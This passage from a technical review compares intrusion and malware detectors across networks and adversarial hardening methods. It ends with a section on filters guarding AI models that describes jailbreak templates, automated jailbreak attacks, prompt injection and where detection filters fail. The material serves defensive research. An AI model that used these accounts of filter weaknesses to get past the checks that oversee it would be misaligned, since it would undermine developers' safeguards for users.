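Detectors trained on the other network caught about as many attacks as those trained on the network being tested. Much of the apparent failure to transfer is therefore a failure to recognise a new campaign, which would also happen on the network where the detector was trained. On the 2017 data, moving the detectors mainly increased false alarms, by a factor of almost four, but on the 2018 data it slightly reduced them.

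The comparison may understate the damage from changing networks. Some attacks occurred only once in each dataset, so a detector tested on a held-out campaign might have had no example of that attack in training, while the detector moved from the other year had one. This gave the moved detectors an advantage.

Within one network, the best F1 on held-out campaigns rose from 0.596 to 0.949 when the flows and labels in the 2017 dataset were corrected. The corrected version also left out failed attacks, which probably made the task easier.

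But correcting the datasets did not help detectors work on other networks. In Cantone and colleagues' tests, the average correlation between networks was 0.36 with the original datasets and 0.19 with the corrected ones. Their corrections came from a different team than those Campos used, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable. Still, accurate labels can't make up for the lack of variety in attacks that the datasets' creators staged with one tool and one group of settings.

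Real attackers use more varied tools and settings, so knowledge of attacks learned from real incidents might transfer better than these tests suggest. But the tests may understate false alarms. The same software generated the benign traffic for both the 2017 and 2018 datasets by imitating a group of real users, so the two laboratory networks probably have more in common than two companies would. Nobody in the studies above moved a detector between two working companies, so the size of either effect is unknown.

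### What the new site has to supply

The remedies differ mainly in how much they demand from the new site.

| Remedy | Traffic from the new site | Labels from the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Set a new cut-off | Thousands of benign flows | A check that the traffic is clean |
| Use fewer or coarser features | None | None |
| Train on local benign traffic and borrowed attacks | A large benign sample | Benign labels only |
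| Train on several other networks | None | None |
| Join federated training | Training data, which stays on site | Usually attacks and benign flows |
| Retrain on a small local sample | Attacks and benign flows | Thousands in the industrial test |
| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled traffic | Few or none |

These are the requirements for building the detector. To find out whether it works, every site also needs some labelled attacks of its own.

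Setting a new cut-off on local benign traffic takes the least work. With 10,000 benign flows and a target false positive rate of 0.1%, ten flows would lie above the cut-off, which is enough for a rough setting. If an attack is hidden in the sample, the team may set the cut-off too high and miss similar attacks later.

A new cut-off can reduce false alarms to a tolerable number, but it can't improve how the detector ranks flows. In Cantone and colleagues' tests, average AUROC, which measures this ranking independently of the cut-off, fell from 0.99 within a dataset to 0.70 between networks. So most of the detectors could still rank attacks above benign traffic to some extent, but much less reliably.

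How much a new cut-off can help depends on the model. XGBoost, trained on the corrected 2018 data and tested on the corrected 2017 data, had an F1 of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.81, so a different cut-off might have improved its F1 considerably. A decision tree in the same test had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, so no cut-off could have made it useful.

### Fewer or coarser features

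A detector with less detail to memorise might rely on more general signs of attack. Cantone and colleagues tried between one and 20 features, and three to five gave the best result in 11 of 16 cross-network comparisons. The simplest of their four models, a linear one, was the worst within datasets. Between networks it had both the best single result, a correlation of 0.60, and the worst, −0.15, and an operator couldn't have known in advance which to expect.

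Grouping ports into coarser categories didn't stop the industrial detectors from failing on another network, and removing ports altogether may not be enough either. Hakim and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bilal and colleagues (2026) left out both ports and network addresses, and macro-F1 still dropped by up to 30 points between industrial datasets.

Removing any feature also makes some attacks harder to recognise. For example, a scan of many ports is hard to spot without port numbers. Removing features requires no local data, but a team should compare the simpler detector with the full one on local traffic before assuming it is more portable.

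### Borrowing attacks from other networks

A new site usually has plenty of benign traffic and few known attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore developed XeNIDS, a framework that combines one network's benign traffic with attacks recorded on others. It works in four steps:

1. It converts all the datasets to the same features and units, and replaces exact addresses and ports with broad categories.
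2. It separates benign flows from attacks, and sorts the attacks by type.
3. It combines benign flows from the home network with the chosen attacks to make training and test sets.
4. It trains a separate random forest for each type of attack and tests the whole group.

One home network was CTU-13, a dataset that contains only botnet attacks, in which an intruder remotely controls infected machines. Detectors trained on CTU-13 attacks had an F1 of 0.981 on attacks from that dataset. The table shows their F1 on attacks from all four datasets in the experiment, before and after the researchers added borrowed attacks to the training data.

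| Type of attack | CTU-13 attacks only | Borrowed attacks added |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.800 | 0.988 |
| Denial of service | 0.381 | 0.999 |
| Other | 0.497 | 0.989 |

Apruzzese and colleagues report a false positive rate below 0.1% before and after. The benign flows in training and testing always came from the home network, so false alarms should stay low after installation too. They advise against using another network's benign traffic because networks differ so much.

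However, detectors could have achieved these high scores by recognising foreign traffic, whether or not it was malicious. In the tests on borrowed attacks, every benign flow came from the home network and every attack came from somewhere else. In one variant the researchers used only borrowed attacks, and F1 was at least 0.986 for every network and type of attack. On UNSW-NB15, detectors scored 0.999 on borrowed botnet attacks but only 0.886 on the network's own, which suggests that the borrowed attacks were easier to detect because they came from another network.

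Apruzzese and colleagues recognise this danger. They examined detectors for one botnet, Rbot, on four home networks and found that the most important features differed from detector to detector. If all four had learned the botnet's behaviour, those features should have been more alike. They conclude that they can't rule out traces of the original networks in the data.

The experiment also assumed that each flow goes to the detector best suited to it. In practice, nobody knows in advance which type of attack a flow belongs to. Running all the detectors on every flow would avoid this problem, but their false alarms would add up.

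A simple check would be to run the finished detector on benign traffic from the network that supplied the attacks. If it flags that traffic, it has learned to recognise the network. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend a more demanding test, in which the network's owners infect some of their own machines with the malware and see whether the detector detects the infections. The owners know which machines they infected and when, so the test also produces labelled local attacks with little work for an analyst.

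Borrowed data is also a security risk, because an attacker may have tampered with it. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an experiment in which corrupting 5% of the training data multiplied the false positive rate by five.

### Training on several networks

Another approach is to train one detector on complete datasets from several networks, so that a shortcut learned from one fails on the others. The datasets first need a common format. *Improving the Reliability of Network Intrusion Detection Systems through Dataset Integration* (Magán-Carrión, Urda and colleagues, 2021) replaces the original features with counts of how many flows in a batch have each property, such as a particular protocol. This allows datasets with very different columns to be combined.

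They merged three datasets this way and report that two kinds of model generalised considerably better when trained on the merged data than on one dataset. The method needs no labels from the new site. But each alarm refers to a whole batch of flows, so an analyst has to search the batch for the attack.

Organisations often can't share their traffic for privacy reasons. In federated training, each trains the model on its own data and shares only the parameters, which a central server combines. Cantone and colleagues report that Sarhan and colleagues tried this in 2023 with two networks, UNSW-NB15 and BoT-IoT. Training on BoT-IoT alone gave an average F1 of 0.09 on UNSW-NB15. Training on the merged data gave 0.96 across both networks, and federated training gave 0.91.

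So the detector scored about five points lower with federated training than with shared data. Both networks had contributed to the training, though, so the result doesn't show how the detector would do on a third. Cantone and colleagues point out that the other federated studies they reviewed have the same limitation, and recommend testing on a network that took no part in training. The published results are relevant to an organisation willing to join the training with its own labelled data, but they are weak evidence for one that wants to install the finished detector without contributing data.

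### A small labelled sample from the new network

Hakim and colleagues tested whether some labelled flows from Gotham could repair their detectors. They retrained the decision tree on its original data plus the new flows, and continued training the neural networks briefly on the new flows alone.

The results varied widely between models. One neural network reached an F1 of 0.585 with 2,961 labelled flows, but only 0.429 with 14,805. The decision tree didn't improve until it had 14,805 flows, when its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The other two networks gained little or nothing. Since each kind of model had its own update method, it's unclear whether the model or the method made the difference.

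At 80 labels a day, an analyst would need 37 days to label 2,961 flows and 185 days to label 14,805. The 80-a-day rate comes from malware analysis, and flows may be quicker to label because an analyst who identifies one attack can often label hundreds of its flows at once. But those flows would be similar, so the detector would learn less from them than from the same number of unrelated flows.

Hakim and colleagues give no result for a detector trained only on the local sample. A site that has to label thousands of flows anyway should compare such a detector with the adapted one, because the old detector may contribute nothing.

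Domain adaptation aims to reduce the number of labels needed by also using unlabelled local traffic. Li and colleagues' Windows detector, AdvDA, takes this approach, training the model to represent old and new data similarly. According to Hakim and colleagues, Singla and colleagues applied the same idea to intrusion detection and recovered performance with a small fraction of the labelled data otherwise needed.

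The method could fail if the two networks have very different shares of attacks. For example, half of the training flows might be attacks, compared with only one in ten thousand flows at the new site. Making the two sets look alike may then push benign local flows towards the attacks in the training data and cause false alarms. The team would still need labelled local flows to check whether this had happened.

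### Does resistance to evasion move with the detector?

Hakim and colleagues also attacked their four detectors on the original network. The attack changed feature values using only the detector's answers. Accuracy on 100 test inputs started at 94–95% and fell by about 45 percentage points for the decision tree and one neural network, and by 88 points for the other two neural networks.

The two detectors that were easiest to fool had the best F1 on Gotham, at 0.25 and 0.28, compared with 0.18 and 0.19 for the others. On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, the decision tree scored highest, but only because it flagged almost everything. Hakim and colleagues conclude that a detector's resistance to evasion is unrelated to how well it works on another network.

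Four models, 100 inputs and a single run are too few to establish that. The researchers also hadn't hardened any of the detectors, and the attack could produce feature values that no real traffic has. The experiment does show that a detector can resist an attack comparatively well on its original network and still fail on another.

It doesn't show whether a hardened detector stays resistant after a move, because the attacks took place only on the original network. Local retraining could weaken the protection, as ordinary updates did for the Android detectors that McFadden and colleagues tested. A team that retrains a hardened detector for a new site should therefore plan to harden it again with altered local attacks. Labelled attacks are usually the scarcest data at a new site, so the team may have to stage some first.

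## Do defences carry over from one kind of data to another?

A network detector can run at a second site, even if it performs badly there, but it can't process programs or text. The method of defence may still be reusable. Researchers developed hardening on images, but the formula from Mądry and colleagues applies to any data for which the defender can describe what an attacker can change. That description takes one line for images but far more work for programs and traffic, and a poor one can leave the hardened detector as easy to evade as before.

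### Why pixels are easier than packets

An attacker can change one pixel of an image without touching the others, and the result is still an image. A modified program still has to run, and most random changes to its bytes would break it. An attacker has more freedom with a network flow than with a program, but the recording software calculates all the flow's features from the same packets, so their values have to be consistent with each other.

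The table uses an invented malicious flow of ten packets. It shows what a feature-space attack might do to the flow's record, and what happens if the attacker really sends five more packets of 100 bytes each over one extra second.

| Feature | Original flow | Feature-space attack | Five packets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Total bytes | 5,000 | 4,500 | 5,500 |
| Average packet size | 500 | 550 | 367 |
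| Duration in seconds | 2 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 2,300 | 1,833 |

The feature-space attack changes each value slightly and separately, in whichever direction lowers the detector's score. The resulting flow is impossible because twelve packets averaging 550 bytes add up to 6,600 bytes, not 4,500, and 4,500 bytes in 2.2 seconds is 2,045 bytes per second, not 2,300. Sending real packets changes all five values at once, so the attacker can't set them independently.

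Unconstrained attacks normally produce such contradictions. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, checked altered flows against eight rules of this kind. On average, 74% to 93% of the flows broke a given rule, depending on the attack and its strength.

### Training on impossible examples

Unrealistic examples might still be good enough for training, and they take much less time to make. In 2022, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on seven datasets covering three kinds of data. They hardened some models on unrealistic examples and others on the same number of realistic ones, then attacked both groups with realistic examples and compared the results.

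The text models classified film reviews, tweets and news stories. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, so "poorly executed comedy" becomes "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, swaps characters, so the same phrase becomes "pKorly executed comedy". A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the DeepWordBug examples that fooled the models, but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.

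The network models were trained to detect three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut. Here the unrealistic attack was PGD (projected gradient descent), the step-by-step search that Mądry and colleagues use. The realistic attack, FENCE, also uses the model's gradients, but when it changes a feature, it adjusts related features to match. All of FENCE's flows satisfied the consistency rules, and none of PGD's did.

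For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which alters the program file itself and runs it in a sandbox to check that it still works. The table shows the share of realistically altered inputs that each model classified correctly.

| Data | No hardening | Hardened on unrealistic examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
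| News stories | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnets, the unrealistic examples (PGD) worked as well as the realistic ones (FENCE) and did less harm to ordinary performance. On Virut, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 with PGD and to 0.72 with FENCE. The Rbot model was poor at telling botnet traffic from normal traffic even before hardening, with an AUROC of only 0.64, so a perfect score under attack doesn't make it a useful detector.

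Against the synonym attack TextFooler, text models trained on misspelled examples improved 12% to 31% as much as models trained on TextFooler's synonyms. Against PWWS, another synonym attack, they improved 36% to 56% as much. Training on TextFooler's synonyms also made the models more resistant to PWWS, so resistance can carry over between attacks that work in similar ways. But even realistic hardening left most of the altered inputs misclassified.

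For malware, hardening on PGD examples increased detections by about six files out of 1,069. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a feature-space attack whose examples all obeyed written rules about which values can occur together, yet hardening on them slightly lowered the share of detected files, to 75.8%. Feature values can satisfy every written rule and still be very different from those an attacker can produce by editing a real file.

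The researchers quadrupled the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 and also quadrupled the training on misspelled text, but neither change closed the gap.

### The direction and size of the changes

To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where each attack moved an input. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks move an input the same way and 0 when they move it at right angles. They measured size by

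$$\text{relative size} = \frac{D(x, x')}{D(x, x_{\text{nn}})}$$

where D is distance, x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and x_nn is the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants to imitate. A value of 1 means that the attack moved the input as far as the nearest such example.

| Data | Similarity of direction | Size, unrealistic attack | Size, realistic attack |
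|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

These figures explain the malware result. PGD made tiny changes to nearly all the features. AIMED altered 266 features in every file and made enormous changes in a different direction, mostly to the features that list which system functions a program imports. Training on PGD's examples therefore did not prepare the detector for the region where AIMED's files end up. A few extreme files may account for much of the average size of 42, because one of the published standard deviations, apparently for AIMED, is 629.

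The unrealistic examples worked fully for botnets but only partly for text, even though the two attacks were about as similar in direction and size in both cases. Two other observations help explain the difference. On the Neris data, PGD and FENCE both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so a model that stopped relying on that feature resisted both. In text, the synonym examples were spread much more widely than the misspelled ones, and the misspellings missed many weak spots.

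The botnet result may also overstate the value of training on unrealistic examples, because of how similar the two attacks are rather than anything specific to botnets. FENCE and PGD are both feature-space attacks guided by the model's gradients, and FENCE never had to produce actual packets, whereas AIMED had to produce working files. If someone built an attack that had to produce real botnet traffic, PGD's examples might be a weaker substitute for that attack's own examples in training.

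### What realism costs

Dyrmishi and colleagues also timed each attack.

| Data | Attack | Realistic? | Seconds per example | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | No | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS | Yes | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler | Yes | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Botnet | PGD | No | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 1 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | No | 36 | 18,000 |
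| Malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 22,650 |

At these rates, 1,500 malware examples take three seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED. MoEvA2 has the worst trade-off between time and protection in the table, since it took four-fifths as long as AIMED and gave no protection. For text and botnets, the extra time is small enough that most teams could accept it.

The engineering can be a bigger burden than the computing. Standard software libraries include PGD, so a team only has to prepare its data. MoEvA2 needs someone who knows the data well to write the rules the data must obey as formulas. For example, a malware record can't list more imported functions than the total it gives. AIMED needs an isolated machine because it handles live malware. FENCE is general in theory, but Dyrmishi and colleagues judge that a new use would require rewriting most of its components.

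The number of rules varies widely between datasets. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a collection of tests for models that read tables of numbers, lists 360 rules for a botnet dataset, 14 for phishing links and seven for Windows malware. Each malware rule involves most of that dataset's 24,222 features, so the malware rules aren't the easiest to satisfy despite being the fewest. Some researchers have tried to learn the rules from data instead. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe one such method whose running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

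### Filtering afterwards is not enough

Running a standard attack and discarding the impossible results can greatly understate a model's vulnerability. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show this in *FraudBench*, using financial data. In their dataset of loan applications, the monthly instalment has to follow from the amount, the interest rate and the term. When they filtered the attack's results afterwards, an average of only 3.7 valid records changed the model's answer. When they recalculated the instalment after every step and let the attacker change only what a borrower controls, 2,832 did.

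The model was the same in both tests. Filtering made the model look safe because the attack's search included impossible records, whereas a real fraudster would search only for possible ones.

Limiting what the attacker can change can matter as much as enforcing consistency. On a dataset of online payments, an attack that kept the categories valid produced 94 successful records. Freezing the fields that a customer can't edit cut that to four, because the model relied mostly on those fields.

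Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, found a similar false reassurance with a network detector. The detector reads four features, including two categories, protocol and connection state. The data store each category as a row of zeros with a single 1. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, filled those positions with values as high as 247,739. It changed 81.8% of the detector's answers, but the vast majority of its altered flows were invalid.

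Silva and colleagues developed AURORA, a scoring tool that gives impossible examples almost no weight. On its scale of 0 to 100, the detector's worst-case robustness was 73 against the image attacks but only 13 against attacks that produced valid categories. The most effective of these, A2PM, changed 89.2% of the detector's answers. It took 0.17 seconds for 1,000 flows, compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump, so realistic attacks can be fast when the rules are simple.

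However, these rules may be too simple. They allow any valid protocol, even one the attack couldn't run over, and they don't cover how features relate to each other. Some of A2PM's successful examples may therefore be impossible too.

Zaro's results suggest that consistency rules restrict network attackers less than one might expect. When Zaro recalculated the related values after every step of the attack, a convolutional network's lowest detection rate rose from 90.9% to 94.3%, while a transformer's fell from 94.6% to 93.2%. Two tree-based detectors stayed at 99.8%. This fits the botnet result, where impossible flows were a good substitute for consistent ones. However, even the recalculated flows might not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

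### Eight attacks on fifteen network detectors

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of defences for network traffic. It uses 6.3 million flows from a collection that merges several public datasets. Alatawi altered malicious flows with eight attacks, all designed against one neural network, and tested the altered flows on that network and 14 other detectors. The average detection rate was 87% on ordinary test data and 67% when the test data included altered flows.

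Alatawi then compared three defences: combining several ordinary detectors, hardening each detector separately, and hardening an ensemble of decision trees. The hardened models learn to label flows as normal, attack or altered attack. The table shows how often altered flows were classified as normal. FGSM is a one-step version of PGD, and CW∞ searches for the smallest change that evades detection.

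| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Hardened detectors | Hardened ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| FGSM | 95% | 3% | 0% |
| CW∞ | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Average of all eight | about 56% | 25% | 3% |

Combining ordinary detectors into an ensemble did not defend against PGD, presumably because they shared the same weakness. Hardening the detectors separately stopped PGD but worked less well than the ordinary ensemble against CW∞. The hardened ensemble stopped every attack except ZOO, which estimates gradients from repeated queries and still succeeded 27% of the time. The size of the overall improvement is uncertain because Alatawi gives the average attack success rate without any defence as 41% in one place and 56% in another.

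A bigger concern is that the hardened ensemble may have learned only to recognise the output of eight attack programs rather than to resist disguised attacks in general. The same attacks, with the same settings, produced both the training and the test examples. A second model identified which attack had altered a flow with 97% accuracy, and its F1 was 1.00 for PGD, FGSM and two others, so the attacks evidently leave clear marks. They also changed feature values without any rules to keep the traffic realistic, so some of those marks may be contradictions that a real attacker's packets could never contain.

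*Phantomware* (2026) raises the same objection to EXE-scanner, a malware detector trained entirely on altered files. Its developers tested it on the attacks that had produced its training data, so its resistance to other attacks is unknown. This matters because Li and colleagues found, in tests on Windows malware, that hardening against one type of attack did not reliably protect against another.

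### Resistance to disguise and detection of new attacks

A detector that withstands many altered versions of known attacks may still miss unknown ones. Zaro tested how well detectors catch unknown attacks by leaving one family of attacks, such as port scans or password guessing, out of training at a time and measuring how many of that family's flows the detector caught. Zaro fixed the false positive rate at 1% and used no hardened detectors.

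| Detector | Altered known attacks, 2017 data | Unseen families, 2017 data | Unseen families, 2018 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 83.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 71.0% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 28.5% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | Not tested |

The random forest and XGBoost were equally hard to fool with altered flows, but on the 2017 data XGBoost caught only about half as many attacks from unseen families. An altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, whereas a new family may be far from any known attack. The results also depended heavily on which flows Zaro happened to sample for training. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of five runs and less than 26% in the other three.

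The high scores against altered attacks may be partly due to the limits Zaro set on what the attacker could change. Many features describe the victim's replies, which the attacker can't set directly, and the tree-based detectors may rely on those features. Zaro suggests this explanation but doesn't test it.

Hardening can also fail to carry over between datasets of the same kind. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) covers five detectors of faked faces, three families of attack and two collections of images. Hardening had limited effect across the two collections, and it made the detectors easier to fool in some of the cases where attacker and defender had least in common. Pixels can change freely, so the difficulty of writing realistic rules can't explain these results.

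### What a team can reuse

The training loop carries over most easily, but its results can vary widely. Simonetto and colleagues applied it to five kinds of neural network. On phishing links, it raised accuracy under attack from 9% to 57% for one network and from 11% to 92% for another. On botnet traffic, the network that had reached 92% on phishing links fell from 96% to 0.2% accuracy on unaltered inputs.

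Zeng and colleagues saw similar variation between datasets. They measured the area under the curve of precision against detection rate while the model was under attack. Hardening tripled this area on the loan data, from 0.105 to 0.316, but raised it only from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments, where the attack had done little damage to the unhardened model. The training examples apparently came from the version of the attack without the financial rules. If so, the loan data are another case in which training on unrealistic examples protected the model.

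| Part of the defence | Reusable? | What a new kind of data requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training loop | Yes | New settings, and a check on unaltered inputs |
| Evaluation method | Yes | Realistic attacks, some of them kept out of training |
| Software that checks rules | Mostly | The rules themselves |
| Allowed changes | No | An expert's account of what attackers control |
| Attack generator | Rarely | A way to alter real files, traffic or text and keep them working |
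| Limits on the size of a change | No | A limit that means something for the new features |
| Alarm cut-off | No | Scores for benign inputs of the new kind |

Attack generators are built for particular kinds of data. MalGuise, the program-altering attack that Li and colleagues used, works on 32-bit Windows programs and adds at most 5% to a file's size. It would not help with Android apps or network flows. The effect of a limit on the size of a change also depends on the data. Zaro's limit of 0.2 lets an attacker roughly double a typical traffic feature, but would allow a quite different change to pixels.

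Hardening shifts the detector's scores, so the cut-off has to be reset even if the data stay the same. In Li and colleagues' tests, each hardened version needed its own cut-off to reach the same false positive rate.

A team could also build resistance into the features instead of the training. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues for this on the grounds that experts can use a program's structure when they design features, which general-purpose models can't do. MalSets, the Android detector whose score can't fall when an attacker adds something, works in a similar way. The approach could be applied to other data, but a team would first have to find features that attackers can change in only one direction.

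Before generating thousands of realistic examples, a team can run a small trial. AIMED would take about 75 minutes to generate 100 altered programs. The team can compare the direction and size of the alterations with those in unrealistic examples, harden one copy of the detector on each set, and attack both copies with realistic examples kept out of training. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, generating more of them won't help. They tested this on text and malware with up to four times as many examples, so it is a sensible reason to stop early, though it may not hold in every case.

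## Do filters for AI models face the same costs?

Developers of filters for AI models also pay for labels, retraining and false alarms, but in different proportions. A language model can write much of the training data, so people have less to label. But the filter has to check every message, which can become the largest expense.

The filters look for two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection diverts a model from the user's task with an instruction hidden in material the model is processing, such as an email or a web page. Some filters check only the incoming text, and others also check the model's answers.

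A filter is separate from the chatbot, so its developer can update it much more often. Piet and colleagues used a language model with three billion parameters, which is small enough to retrain every week. A large model's safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts came from conversations with a public chatbot. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users shared and voted on reusable templates, each with a gap for a harmful request. The researchers used the votes to estimate each template's popularity, drew ten jailbreaks for each day and filled every gap with a different request.

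They trained a filter on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They compared it with two filters that they retrained every week, one on human labels for all the prompts so far and the other on its own predicted labels. The table shows detection rates at two false positive rates.

| Method | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
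|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter limit, the fixed filter missed 42 of every 1,000 jailbreaks and the retrained filters missed three. Self-labelling removed the need for an analyst to label everything after the first month, which would have meant reading about 21,000 prompts. At 80 a day, that would take roughly 260 days, although an analyst can probably read a prompt faster than analyse a program.

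Self-labelling worked much better here than it did for most malware detectors. Piet and colleagues attribute this to slow drift, which let the filter label each week's prompts almost perfectly. The dataset probably helped too, since the 3,000 jailbreaks from the website used only 76 templates, so each template appeared about 40 times on average. The researchers also left out jailbreaks that take several messages or work for only one request, and these may change faster.

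Self-labelling worked less well when the filter started with one week of human labels instead of a month. The next table uses a false positive rate of 0.3%, because the self-labelling filter with one week of starting data could not reach 0.1%.

| Starting labels | Retraining interval | No retraining | Its own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
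| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With one week of labels, monthly self-labelling was barely better than leaving the filter unchanged, and at a false positive rate of 1% it was worse. But with a month of labels, monthly and weekly retraining both detected 99.7% of jailbreaks in the last month of data. A team that labels more prompts at the start may therefore need fewer updates later.

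Attempts to save computing also weakened self-labelling. When the filter retrained on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about, it detected 97.8% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, slightly fewer than the fixed filter. A model about a third of the size detected 99.7% with human labels but only 94.6% with its own labels. Piet and colleagues ran each of these extra tests once, so small differences may be due to chance.

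### Attacks unlike the training data

The study assumes that attackers don't know about the filter or adapt to it. The people who wrote these jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to get past the safety training of chatbots, so none of them changed tactics when an updated filter began to catch their prompts. The results show that retraining can keep up with drift, but they don't test it against people who respond to each update.

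Self-labelling also works only if new attacks resemble old ones. Piet and colleagues tested the filter on jailbreaks from two automated attack programs, GCG and AutoDAN, which were absent from its training data. The filter detected 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that did. If it had then been retrained on its own labels, it would have learned to treat most of these attacks as benign.

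To find unfamiliar jailbreaks, the researchers built a second system, active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does instead of how it looks:

1. It checks whether the chatbot's answer was harmful, and drops the prompt if it wasn't.
2. A language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the harmful request.
3. The system combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests and sends them to a small chatbot.
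4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak.

Active monitoring detected 79% of the harmful GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN ones, and wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts. It needs no labels, but it acts only after the chatbot has answered. Its main use would be to find new attacks that an analyst could add to the filter's training data.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) proposes updating a filter only when a prompt looks unlike the filter's training data. This could avoid many updates, but an attack that resembles ordinary prompts wouldn't trigger one. *AdaptiveGuard* also lists forgetting as a concern, meaning that an updated filter may lose some of what it learned earlier.

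### High test scores that don't carry over

Developers often train and test filters on prompts from the same public datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the filters' test scores. The study combined 18 datasets, totaling about 105,000 prompts, then repeatedly trained a filter on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out.

The filters were probes, simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Fomin scored them by AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate. This is the same measure as the AUROC used in the network tests, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

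| Language model | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the overstatement at 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model imply nearly 17. Some of the gap may come from pooling scores from separately trained filters, which can use different scales. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets. With Llama, it dropped from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset and only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, so a team couldn't have predicted the loss from the ordinary test.

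As with network traffic, shortcuts are a likely cause. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only benign prompts, so a filter could label those prompts correctly just by recognising their dataset. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's internal numbers 89% of the time. However, removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts hardly changed the AUC, and Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training data, changed the result by −1.75 to +0.7 points. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers Google's work on detecting cyber misuse, likewise concludes that changes in the data remain difficult for both probes and language models used as filters.

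*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested filters for prompt injection on text from specialised subjects. For each subject, it used 250 benign texts from public collections, such as court cases or computer code, and 250 attacks that a language model wrote in that subject's vocabulary. The table compares DistilBERT, a small language model, with a simpler model based on the words and word pairs in a prompt.

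| Subject | DistilBERT, detection | DistilBERT, false positives | Word model, detection | Word model, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Legal | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

Both filters worked well on medical and financial text. On legal text, they blocked about a quarter of the harmless material. DistilBERT's false positive rate there was 25.4%, but this figure is rough because the rate varied greatly between five training runs. On code, DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks.

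Harmless prompts about security caused even more false alarms. The best filter that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data, but it blocked 31% of 872 of these prompts from public collections. The researchers chose the prompts because they were about security, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be lower. Two people who checked 200 of the harmless prompts disagreed on only one, so wrong labels don't explain the result.

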